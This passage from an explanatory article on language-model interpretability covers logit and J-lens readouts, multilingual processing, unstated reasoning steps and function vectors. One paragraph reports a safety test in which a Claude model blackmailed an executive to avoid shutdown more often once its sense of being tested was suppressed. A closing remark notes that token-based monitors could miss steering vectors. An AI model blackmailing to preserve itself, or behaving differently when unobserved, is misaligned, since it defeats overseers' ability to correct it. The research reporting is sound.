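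Phrases like this are much more informative than a list of separate tokens. On held-out text, however, they accounted for an average of only 31% of the vectors' variance, even after the correction for coordinates that vary a lot, so they are at best a partial description. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training two extra models.

### English words in the middle of a translation

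Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied the Llama 2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. They designed prompts to have one obvious next token that clearly belongs to one language. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" and an opening quotation mark, so the correct next token was 花 ("flower"). For the Chinese tests, they chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so that they could read the probability of each version directly from the logit lens.

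They avoided the tuned lens because it would tend to decode intermediate vectors as the final Chinese answer, hiding the effect they were looking for.

In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, the readouts at the last position went through three phases:

- **Layers 1 to 40.** Neither "flower" nor 花 had a noticeable probability. The readout had an entropy of about 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.
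- **Layers 41 to 70.** The entropy fell to between 1 and 2 bits, and the English word was the more probable of the two.
- **Layers 71 to 80.** The Chinese word overtook the English one.

Results were similar for the 7B and 13B models and for a fill-in-the-blank task. Results in German, French and Russian were consistent.

Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of each vector can affect the logits at all. Their measure, token energy, is

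E² = (mean squared cosine between h and the output rows) / (mean squared cosine among the output rows)

In a model with two output rows, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the mean squared cosine among the rows, including each row with itself, is 0.5. The vector (3, 0, 4) has cosines of 0.6 and 0 with the rows, so its mean squared cosine is 0.18 and E is √(0.18/0.5) = 0.6. The third component, 4, is perpendicular to both rows and lowers E, although a later layer could still use it.

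In Llama 2 70B, E stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, just as Chinese overtook English. During the English phase, most of the vector therefore lay in directions that hardly affect the readout.

### Two readings of the English phase

According to one reading, the model translates its input into English, works out the answer in English, and then translates that answer into the output language. Considerable evidence supports this reading. The middle-layer readouts confidently rank an English word above its Chinese counterpart, rather than showing a vague mixture of languages. When Wendler and colleagues mapped the vectors and tokens in two dimensions, the paths ran through a cluster of English tokens before reaching the Chinese ones. English also rose first when the task was only to repeat a German, French or Russian word, which requires no translation. It is also reasonable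 to expect a model that has seen hundreds of times more English than Chinese to reuse what it learned in English. Other researchers have improved models' answers by explicitly having them translate prompts into English first.

Wendler and colleagues prefer the other reading, that the middle layers represent a concept which belongs to no language but lies closer to the English output rows. They illustrate it with a sphere on which one axis stands for language, one for the concept and one for everything else. A simplified version with four tokens shows how this could produce an English phase:

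- "flower" = (−1, 2, 0)
- 花 = (2, 1, 0)
- "book" = (−1, −2, 0)
- 书, "book" in Chinese, = (2, −1, 0)

The first coordinate represents language, with negative values for English and positive values for Chinese. The second represents the concept, distinguishing flowers from books, and the third doesn't affect the output. The vector (0, 1, 3) has a language coordinate of zero, yet its readout gives "flower" 70% and 花 26%, because the row for "flower" has a larger concept coordinate than the row for 花. If a late layer adds (1, 0, 0), 花 rises to 79% and "flower" drops to 11%. The readout appears to switch from English to Chinese, although the vector never encoded English.

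The logit lens would also rank "flower" first for a vector that did encode English, such as (−1, 1, 3), so it can't distinguish between the readings. The low token energy can't either. It is consistent with a language-neutral concept, but a vector that encoded an English word plus a lot of context would also have it.

The tokenizer may account for part of the effect. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English, or faster. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. If a word has its own token, the intermediate vector could match that token instead of an English one. Wendler and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation but don't test it separately.

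### Moving concepts between languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the readings by intervening on Llama 2 7B. They ran the model on two translation prompts, for example "book" from German to Italian and "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied the vector at the last position of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time, over 200 pairs of prompts. The most probable answer depended on the layer:

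| Layer of the copied vector | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

From layer 12, the vector specifies the output language, but the remaining layers still take the concept from the lemon prompt. From about layer 17, the vector specifies both. The middle row of the table shows that an intervention can change the language without changing the concept.

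The vector already encodes the output language by layer 12, before the logit lens starts to show English at about layer 16, near the middle of the network. This is hard to reconcile with the popular idea that a model settles on an answer in English and converts it at the last moment. It is still compatible with the model working through English while the vector encodes that the output must be in Chinese.

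Dumas and colleagues then tested whether each language has its own version of a concept, in which case averaging the vectors for "book" from several languages should give a useless mixture. They took vectors from the last token of the word to be translated, averaged them over prompts in different languages and inserted the average into the lemon prompt. When they did this from layer 15 or earlier, the model produced the Chinese word for "book". It translated better with the average than with a vector from a single language, and it could also write a definition of the concept from the average.

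These results are strong evidence that the model uses a representation shared across languages. Dumas and colleagues call it language-agnostic, but their averaging test doesn't rule out that the representation is English. If the model converted each word into English early on, the vectors from different languages would already agree, so averaging them would do no harm and might remove some noise.

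The J-lens offers more direct evidence that English-labelled directions affect the model's answers. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小, "small", the middle-layer readouts included "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Replacing the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大, "big", to 长, "long". They say the model "thinks in English" in some sense, and note that the word "Chinese" also appears in the readouts.

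The model evidently uses these directions, but their English labels may result from the lens rather than the model. If most of the text used to compute the J-lens's averages is English, a direction that represents largeness in any language will get an English label. The same problem affects any experiment that identifies a direction by its closest token.

### Models trained on other mixtures of languages

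Dumas and colleagues found similar results in six other models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages, so the shared representation is not specific to Llama 2's training data. They also discuss work by Fierro and colleagues (2025) on factual questions in models with a more balanced mixture of languages. Those models also shared much of their processing across all the languages, but the concept entered the vector before the output language. The order probably depends on the task, because the examples in a translation prompt establish the output language before the word to be translated appears, while a factual question has no such examples.

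*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* found that English tokens were closest to Llama 3's vectors for Chinese text. According to Dumas and colleagues, its readouts also tended towards English for inputs other than text. Those inputs contain no foreign words to translate, so the English tokens may simply be the nearest labels the readout finds for a concept.

Together, the experiments favour a shared concept over word-for-word translation through English. It is harder to settle whether that concept is language-neutral, and testing a model with a different training mixture might not help much. A model trained mostly on Chinese would be expected to show a Chinese phase whether it pivots through Chinese or its concepts lie closest to Chinese rows.

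A better test of whether a model translates through English words or through concepts could use words whose meanings are split between separate words in another language. English uses "spring" for both a season and a metal coil, while French has "printemps" and "ressort". A model that translates from French to German through the English word should sometimes confuse the two meanings, while a model that goes through the concept should not. Wendler and colleagues mention such shared words as a promising basis for future experiments on the effects of an English bias.

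## Unspoken concepts in the middle layers

A translation prompt contains a word for the concept that the vectors encode. Other prompts require a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can first identify the animal as a spider and then retrieve the number of legs. If it works this way, some intermediate vector should encode "spider", although the prompt doesn't contain the word and the next token is "8".

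### A two-step question, layer by layer

A transformer could answer the spider question as follows:

1. In the early layers, attention collects information about "animal", "spins" and "webs" at one position.
2. An MLP block responds to this combination and adds an update along a direction that represents spiders.
3. Attention carries this information to the last position, where the vector already encodes a request for a number of legs.
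4. A later MLP block responds to the spider and the request together, and its update raises the logit of "8".

The intermediate concept has to appear before the layer that uses it. If the spider direction first appears at layer 30 and the block that stores leg counts is in layer 25, the model can't look up the number of legs, even though its weights contain both facts.

Biran and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Hopping Too Late*, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They found that models identified John Lennon in early layers and answered the full question only in later ones. When a model answered incorrectly, the researchers copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the layers in between processed it a second time. In up to 66% of these cases, at least one such copy led to the right answer. Since they tried many pairs of layers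 and counted a single success, the figure probably overstates how often the order of the layers caused the error.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" to test separately whether models identify the singer and whether they then use that to recall his mother. For some types of question, they found signs of both steps in more than 80% of prompts. On average, however, the evidence for the second step was moderate, and larger models improved at the first step but not the second. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Li and colleagues decoded the unstated entity with the logit lens and changed the answer by patching along the decoded directions.

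Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the J-lens, which ranks tokens by a vector's average effect on the output. They also followed a calculation with two intermediate results, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers with 49. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 were all missing from the top ranks in the first third of the network, then rose together. The number 21 reached the top first, at about layer 71 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching identified the same depths, so the order doesn't seem to come from the lens.

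### Splitting a vector into J-lens directions

The J-lens gives each token a direction at every layer. Because there are far more tokens than coordinates, a typical vector equals a sum of these directions in countless ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions and no negative weights:

h ≈ c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + … + c_k v_k, where every c_i ≥ 0

The J-space is the set of all vectors that equal a weighted sum of k J-lens vectors v_i, where the v_i can come from anywhere in the vocabulary and k is usually at most 25. An intermediate vector's J-space component is the nearest vector in this set, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that component. Trying every set of 25 tokens would take far too long, so the researchers approximate the component with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds one direction at a time and readjusts the weights.

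For example, suppose a model has three J-lens vectors:

- spider = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- ant = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)
- legs = (0, 0, 1, 0)

The dot products of h = (3, 0, 2, 6) with these vectors are 3, 2.4 and 2, so ranking by dot product puts "ant" second, but only because its direction overlaps with that of "spider". With k = 2, the decomposition is 3 × spider + 2 × legs, which leaves "ant" out. The J-space component is (3, 0, 2, 0) and the remainder is (0, 0, 0, 6). The J-space component accounts for 13/49, or about 27%, of the squared length of h.

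The share is smaller in real vectors. Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many directions are active by adding J-lens vectors until another one improved the fit by less than a random direction would. In Sonnet 4.5, the median number of active directions was near zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in the middle band. Together, these directions never explained more than 10% of the vectors' variance beyond what random directions explained.

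Twenty-five directions can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". A few words later, nearly all of the list's 80 animals ranked in the top 25 at some layer of the band, including those the model hadn't read yet. When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six of them ranked that high at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. When a list switched to a new category, the old one disappeared from the readout within a few words. The J-space seems to represent a category through the words that belong to it, and to hold only a few unrelated concepts at once.

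### Holding a concept while writing something else

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At the colon just before the answer, the J-lens ranked "Soccer" highly, and the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the vectors' component along the "Soccer" direction with one of equal size along the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Similar swaps in 14 categories reliably moved the new item towards the top of the output, even though the researchers chose only items outside the model's ten most likely answers.

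This result is expected because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on output tokens. In a more informative experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They added the direction for "lightning" while the model processed the user's message. The model named lightning only at the point in its response where it had to identify the thought, so these directions don't simply make the model output a word at the first opportunity. It reported the planted concept in most trials.

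The model can also represent a concept unrelated to what it is writing. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first in a range of layers, and words such as "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagery" also appeared. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readouts moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then, in later layers, to "seven". In both cases, the readouts switched in the last layers to "edly", the next piece of the word the model was copying.

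Without an instruction about it, the target concept almost never appeared. It appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it, and much more often when the model was told to think about it. With stricter wording, such as "don't think about" the Golden Gate Bridge, the concept appeared in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of these trials, and words beginning with "damn" in 82%. In the base model, before it was trained to be an assistant, those figures were 17% and 30%.

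Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that Claude notices its own lapse. The full paper is more cautious, because the instruction itself may produce these words even if the model follows it. The copying experiments show that the concepts are decodable, but not that the model uses them, since the copied sentence is the same either way.

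### Swapping the intermediate step

For two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues changed the unstated concept and checked whether the answer followed. Let s and t be the original and the new concept. They find the weights c_s and c_t with which the two J-lens vectors best fit h, then exchange them:

h_new = h + (c_t − c_s) v_s + (c_s − c_t) v_t

In the example above, the weights for "spider" and "ant" are 3 and 0. After the swap, the vector is (2.4, 1.8, 2, 6), with the component along "legs" and the remainder unchanged. Making this swap in Sonnet 4.5 at every position of the spider prompt changed the top answer from "8" to "6".

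On 50 two-step questions, the swap put the matching new answer first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap also changed a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word also influenced the word before it.

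The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer in different ranges of layers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model uses the concept to compute the answer.

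Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, discusses a related explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might reach "Paris" by combining a general French direction with a "capital city" direction, without ever identifying the country. Swapping "France" would then work only because "France" and "Paris" share the French direction, so it should work no better than swapping "Paris" in the middle layers. In Sonnet 4.5 it worked better, and Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely.

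Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the same swap works for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Anthropic's summary cites this example as evidence that many computations read from one shared representation. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap put the right answer first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept had only a weak J-lens direction. Either the model doesn't use the J-space for small numbers, or it represents them along different directions from the number tokens.

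### The J-space component and the remainder

If the J-space holds so little of a vector, the rest might contain the same concepts in another form. To compare the two parts, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the J-lens. They recorded the vector just before the model responded to "Tell me about" a concept, then subtracted the average vector for 100 other concepts. They split each concept vector into a J-space component, made from 16 directions, and a remainder. The J-space component held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance.

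For two-step questions, they instead averaged the vectors from several prompts that implied the same unstated concept. They allowed 25 directions, which typically explained 10% to 15% of the variance. The table compares swaps along each part. The first results column is for naming an item from a category, and the second is for 90 two-step questions.

| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five | New answer ranked first |
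|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens weights held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the relevant J-lens weights at their original values, so that later layers couldn't rebuild the new concept in the J-space.

The naming results are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers scaled every change to the same magnitude. A component with 6.5% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so scaling made it nearly four times as large, relative to the remainder, as it normally is. The 59% and 5% therefore compare the parts at equal size rather than at their normal sizes in the model. The 0% is also nearly guaranteed, because a token's J-lens direction near the output is almost the same as its output row, so holding the weight on that direction fixed there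 blocks most ways for the model to name the token.

The drop from 28% to 6% is better evidence, because the researchers held the weights for the intermediate concept fixed, not those for the answer. The remainder evidently affects the answer mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

### Tasks that survive ablation

To test whether the J-space matters for unstated steps but not for most other things a model does, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they would remove intermediate concepts and not the answer. About 25 directions are typically active, so this removed fewer than half of them, although Anthropic's summary describes it as deleting the J-space entirely.

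On two-step questions, accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero in the strongest version, which covered the most layers. On ordinary text, the model's predictions changed much less. The effects on other tasks varied:

- **Little or no effect.** Multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.
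- **Below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5.** Decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, translating and writing sonnets.

Performance on grade-school maths problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold what the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

They interpret the overall pattern as a division between automatic and flexible processing. A simpler division also fits the results. In the tasks the model could still do, it mostly chose from a few options or copied from the text, while in the others it had to come up with its own words. Trivia questions are a good test because they may need only one step of recall, and performance on them still fell sharply. Removing directions that promote tokens might make it harder in general for the model to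 produce an unprompted word, even when the ten most likely next tokens are spared.

More targeted experiments separate the two explanations better by testing different uses of the same fact. In eight passages, the researchers replaced the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another, for example "Spanish" with "French". The model then gave the new language when asked which one the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

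In another test, the model had to continue text whose lines were all of similar width, which requires counting characters. It broke the lines in the right places, yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts. When the researchers asked the model how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke lines. The model therefore has the count in both cases, but only puts it in a form the J-lens can read when it has to state the count.

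The researchers also removed selected concepts in a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Nanda expects that part of this effect is real but considers the experiment confounded, because removing these directions also makes it harder for the model to write that it is in a test, and what it writes affects what it does next.

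### Selection, vocabulary and replication

Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that J-lens directions have a broad influence inside the model. MLP blocks in the middle band amplify these directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small group of attention heads copies them between positions. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads, the model reported a planted thought in 9% of trials instead of 54%. Butlin and colleagues note that the J-lens finds directions by their effect on the output, so unusual effects are unsurprising and might appear even if the directions had little else in common.

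Selection explains less about the two-step swaps, because a direction that raises the score of "ant" does not necessarily make a model answer "6" to a question about legs. Butlin and colleagues agree that the range of effects could not be predicted from how the lens works.

Single-token labels also make it hard to count concepts. Some concepts have several tokens, such as "dog", "Dog" and "chien", and others have none, so the figure of 25 directions could overstate or understate the number of concepts. A list of words doesn't show how the concepts relate. For example, a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model has connected the number to the spider.

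Almost all the results come from Anthropic's own models, whose weights outsiders can't examine. Nanda and two collaborators, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to reproduce them on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, with a J-lens averaged over only 25 prompts. Their results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item before the model names it | Weak but positive effect |
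| Thinking about a concept while copying | Moderate success |
| Multilingual prompts and typing errors | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims hold on Qwen. He thinks the failures may come from mistakes in the experiments or from the model's weaker abilities, and that the two-step questions may have been too easy because they used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. These explanations are reasonable but unconfirmed. The replication supports the claim that J-lens directions carry usable concepts in other models, but not yet the more specific claim that a model first represents an unstated step in those directions and then computes the answer from it.

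Nanda's group also applied the J-lens to Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases. Tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared after ambiguous text, such as a line of verse with no context, and "song" or "poem" followed in later layers. When the group pushed the vectors away from these tokens' directions, Qwen recognised puns and rhymes less often. Removing the directions had little effect, however, and the test used only a few hand-picked prompts. If the finding holds up, the J-lens can sometimes show an operation a model is carrying out as well as the concepts it works with. The lens might miss the same operation with an English vocabulary, which has no single token for the phrase.

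### The comparison with a workspace in the brain

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space using global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from cognitive science. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to all of these processes for reasoning, action and speech. The researchers' claim about Claude concerns only this availability, known as access consciousness. They take no position on whether the model has any subjective experience.

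The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the brain-based version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they regard the J-space as a close analogue. The model can report the J-space's contents, use them in many tasks and bring information into it when a task requires, while routine processing goes on outside it. They add that nobody designed the model to have such a structure, which suggests to them that a workspace may be a general solution to the problem of flexible processing.

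They also describe several differences:

- **Ignition.** In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely, and competes with other information for a place. Their first draft found no evidence of this in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues then added the experiment with mixed country names, in which vectors switched sharply to one country in the middle layers. Dehaene and Naccache still consider ignition not fully demonstrated.
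- **Capacity.** Estimates for human working memory are usually three or four items, compared with about 25 active directions in the J-space. The experiments with word lists suggest that the number of separate ideas is much smaller than 25.
- **Recurrence.** Loops between brain regions can keep information active for some time. A transformer passes information through its layers only once per token, although successive layers, and the text the model has already written, may partly play the same role.
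- **Body and memory.** Claude has no body and forms no lasting memories from a conversation, so they expect it to lack a continuous sense of self.

Dehaene and Naccache proposed tests that researchers use on people, and Gurnee and colleagues ran one of them on the model. They showed it a passage that implied France without naming it, then asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction in the early part of the middle band hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid France about five times as often. The model apparently needs the concept in those layers to avoid naming France, but not to name it.

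Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can cover. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and Butlin and colleagues find strong support for it. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and what effects it has. They see signs of this but aren't convinced, partly because nobody has explained how information gets into the J-space. The strongest claim is that the stream connects specialised modules in the way the theory describes. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of clearly separate modules in the rest of the model.

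The commentators disagree most about subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question to dissolve once researchers understand the processing in enough detail. Butlin and colleagues think the results are a reason to take the possibility of experience in models somewhat more seriously, but they remain highly uncertain, since experience might require a living body or some other condition that the theory leaves out. Nanda says the paper didn't change his view on consciousness much. For him, the important finding is that a model stores intermediate results in a form researchers can partly read, whether or not it resembles a workspace in the brain.

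## Information that token readouts miss

Some of the information in an intermediate vector is about what to do with a word, not which word comes next. Given the prompt "Japan: Tokyo, Peru: Lima, France:", a model has to infer that the task is to name capitals before it can favour "Paris". The vector at the last colon may therefore encode the task before it encodes the answer. The task's encoding need not align with any token's row in the output matrix, so a token readout could miss it completely.

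### Extracting a task from examples

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, isolated the task as follows:

1. Give the model examples of the task and a dummy query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Save the vector at the last arrow after a chosen middle layer.
3. Run the model on a new query alone, such as "Corn →", and replace the arrow's vector at that layer with the saved one.

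The new prompt contains no examples, and the saved vector comes from a prompt about plums. If the model answers "Yellow", the instruction to name a colour must have come from the vector. Across 18 tasks, models with up to 30 billion parameters kept about 80% to 90% of their accuracy with examples in the prompt when given the saved vector instead. Without the vector, they reached only 10% to 20%.

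The vector can also override examples that are still in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA examples that turned verbs into the past tense, but inserted the vector for turning verbs into "-ing" forms. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from individual attention heads. They first averaged each head's output at the last position over many prompts for a task. Then they ran the model on prompts whose example answers they had shuffled, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect across tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is its function vector:

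v = ā_1 + ā_2 + … + ā_10

They added v to the vector at the last position of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that it answers correctly when given ten proper examples. The middle column shows the effect of adding the average of the whole intermediate vector instead of v.

| Prompt | No addition | Average vector | Function vector |
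|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 5.5% | 9.5% | 57.5% |
| Examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 79.5% | 90.8% |

Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J wrote about tulips, windmills and cheese. With the country-to-capital vector added, it wrote about Amsterdam.

The ten heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples and acts like a single representative example. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a separate vector from each prompt to study how much each example contributes.

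### What function vectors decode to

When Todd and colleagues applied the logit lens to their vectors, the country-to-capital vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The vector for plurals gave plural nouns, and the one for antonyms gave words such as "counterpart" and "negate". The English-to-French vector gave nonsense. Hendel and colleagues sometimes found words that name the task. In LLaMA 13B, the top ten tokens included "capital" for country capitals and "English" for translating French into English, although neither word had appeared in the prompts.

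These readouts are informative, but they omit most of the information that makes the vectors work. Todd and colleagues replaced each function vector with a new vector that reproduced only the top 100 tokens of the original's readout and their relative probabilities. Accuracy on antonyms fell from 48% to 5%. Capitals were the exception, where accuracy fell less, from 83% to 58%.

Matching the probabilities of all 50,000 or so tokens nearly restored accuracy for translation into French, to 42% from an original 45%, although the top tokens are nonsense. The low-ranked tokens evidently carry information about the vector that nobody would notice in a ranking. But for capitals, matching every token gave only 29%. Changing a vector in some directions hardly affects any logit, so two vectors can have almost the same readout and still differ in a way that matters to later layers.

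Later layers must combine a function vector for antonyms with the word, because adding a fixed vector v can't turn every word into its opposite. If adding v to "hot" gave "cold" and adding v to "cold" gave "hot", then adding v twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. This fits the finding that function vectors lose most of their effect when researchers add them in late layers, where little computation remains.

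Vectors that represent tasks can, to a limited extent, be added and subtracted to make vectors for new tasks. Todd and colleagues wanted GPT-J to name the capital of the last country in a list. They took the vector for naming the first country's capital, added the vector for copying the last item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first. With the resulting vector, GPT-J was right 60% of the time, compared with 15% with a vector extracted from examples of the task and 32% with ten examples in its prompt. The same method was right only 7% of the time for giving the antonym of the last word and 6% for translating that word into French.

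### Why an instruction needn't read as its answer

The country-to-capital vector is the same whether the query is France or Italy, so it can't contain the answer to either. A small model shows how it could still determine the answer. Suppose the vectors have three coordinates, which stand for France, Italy and a request for a capital. The output rows ignore the third coordinate. A later MLP block has two neurons:

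- σ(France + request − 1), which adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" for each unit of activation.
- σ(Italy + request − 1), which does the same for "Rome".

Here σ turns negative numbers into zero. The vector (1, 0, 0) activates neither neuron. Adding the function vector (0, 0, 1) doesn't change any logits at the layer where the researcher adds it. But the sum, (1, 0, 1), activates the first neuron at 1, which raises the logit of "Paris" by 3. If the query is Italy, the same addition raises the logit of "Rome".

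The J-lens could also miss such a vector, because a request for a capital promotes a different city name in each context, so its average effect on any one name would be small. A word such as "capital" might still rank highly if the request made the model more likely to output it.

We should therefore not expect a task's vector to decode to a particular answer. A readout could show the task's name or the type of answer, and readouts in both 2023 studies sometimes do. The answer should become readable too after the later layers have carried out the task.

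### The gap between steering and decoding

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared steering with logit-lens decoding on 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To make a function vector, Nadaf averaged the last position's vectors over 15 prompts that each contained five examples, then subtracted the average for the same queries without examples. To steer a model, Nadaf added a multiple of this difference while the model processed a new prompt, using the layer and strength that worked best. The logit lens counted as successful on a query if the first token of the correct answer was among its top ten tokens.

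Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens could read the answer but steering failed. With a threshold of 10% accuracy for each method, this happened in only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Both methods passed in 58 combinations, and only steering passed in 10.

One of the largest gaps between steering and the logit lens was for country capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering at layer 4 reached an accuracy of 0.880 with the best prompt wording and averaged 0.665 over eight wordings. The logit lens scored at most 0.056 at any layer, and a version of the tuned lens also scored 0.056. Nadaf counts 14 gaps in this part of the analysis, 13 of which remained with the tuned lens. He concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than its results.

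The conclusion is plausible, but the numbers support it less than they seem to. Both lenses were applied to prompts without the function vector, where Llama produced the right capital only 8% of the time, so there was little reason to expect either lens to find it.

Nadaf also applied the logit lens after steering, and the highest score for capitals was still only 0.078. But at the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so if the steered model names most capitals correctly, the lens should find them there. The scoring probably explains the discrepancy. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens had to rank the answer's first token for the very next position. A model that writes "the city of Paris" could pass the steering test and fail the lens test. Without a common criterion, the results can't show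 how much of the gap comes from hidden computation.

The correction for changed coordinates was also weak. It scaled and shifted each coordinate separately:

corrected h_i = a_i h_i + b_i

This map is diagonal, meaning its matrix has zeros everywhere off the diagonal, so it can't undo a general rotation. In the earlier example, a layer rotated (0, 1), the vector that decoded to London, to (−1, 0). The same rotation sends (0, −1) to (1, 0). A diagonal map gives both rotated vectors the same second coordinate, b_2, so it can't recover the originals, which differ only in that coordinate. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues uses a full matrix, which can move information from one coordinate to another.

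Nadaf calls the diagonal map conservative and argues that its failure is stronger evidence because it can't rotate vectors. But a map's simplicity strengthens the evidence only when the map succeeds, because the answer was then probably close to readable already. A diagonal map can fail because the answer is absent or because it is rotated. Nadaf also fitted the map to the final vector by squared error, which a few large coordinates can dominate, and the map made readouts slightly worse in most of the models. The 13 surviving gaps therefore don't rule out a simple change of coordinates.

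Results from other models better fit the idea that the vector acts as an instruction. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, the logit lens almost never found an object's colour on an unsteered prompt, but steering raised its score from 0.012 to 0.918 at some later layer. Steering also tended to work best on tasks that a model could already partly do without examples, as expected if the vector selects an existing ability.

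Decoding Nadaf's function vectors into tokens mostly produces fragments such as "deo" and "aday", even for vectors with over 90% steering accuracy. On average, under 4% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to any query in the task. Even if the gap is smaller than reported, a monitor that looked only at the tokens could easily miss steering with these vectors.

### Grammar and line lengths

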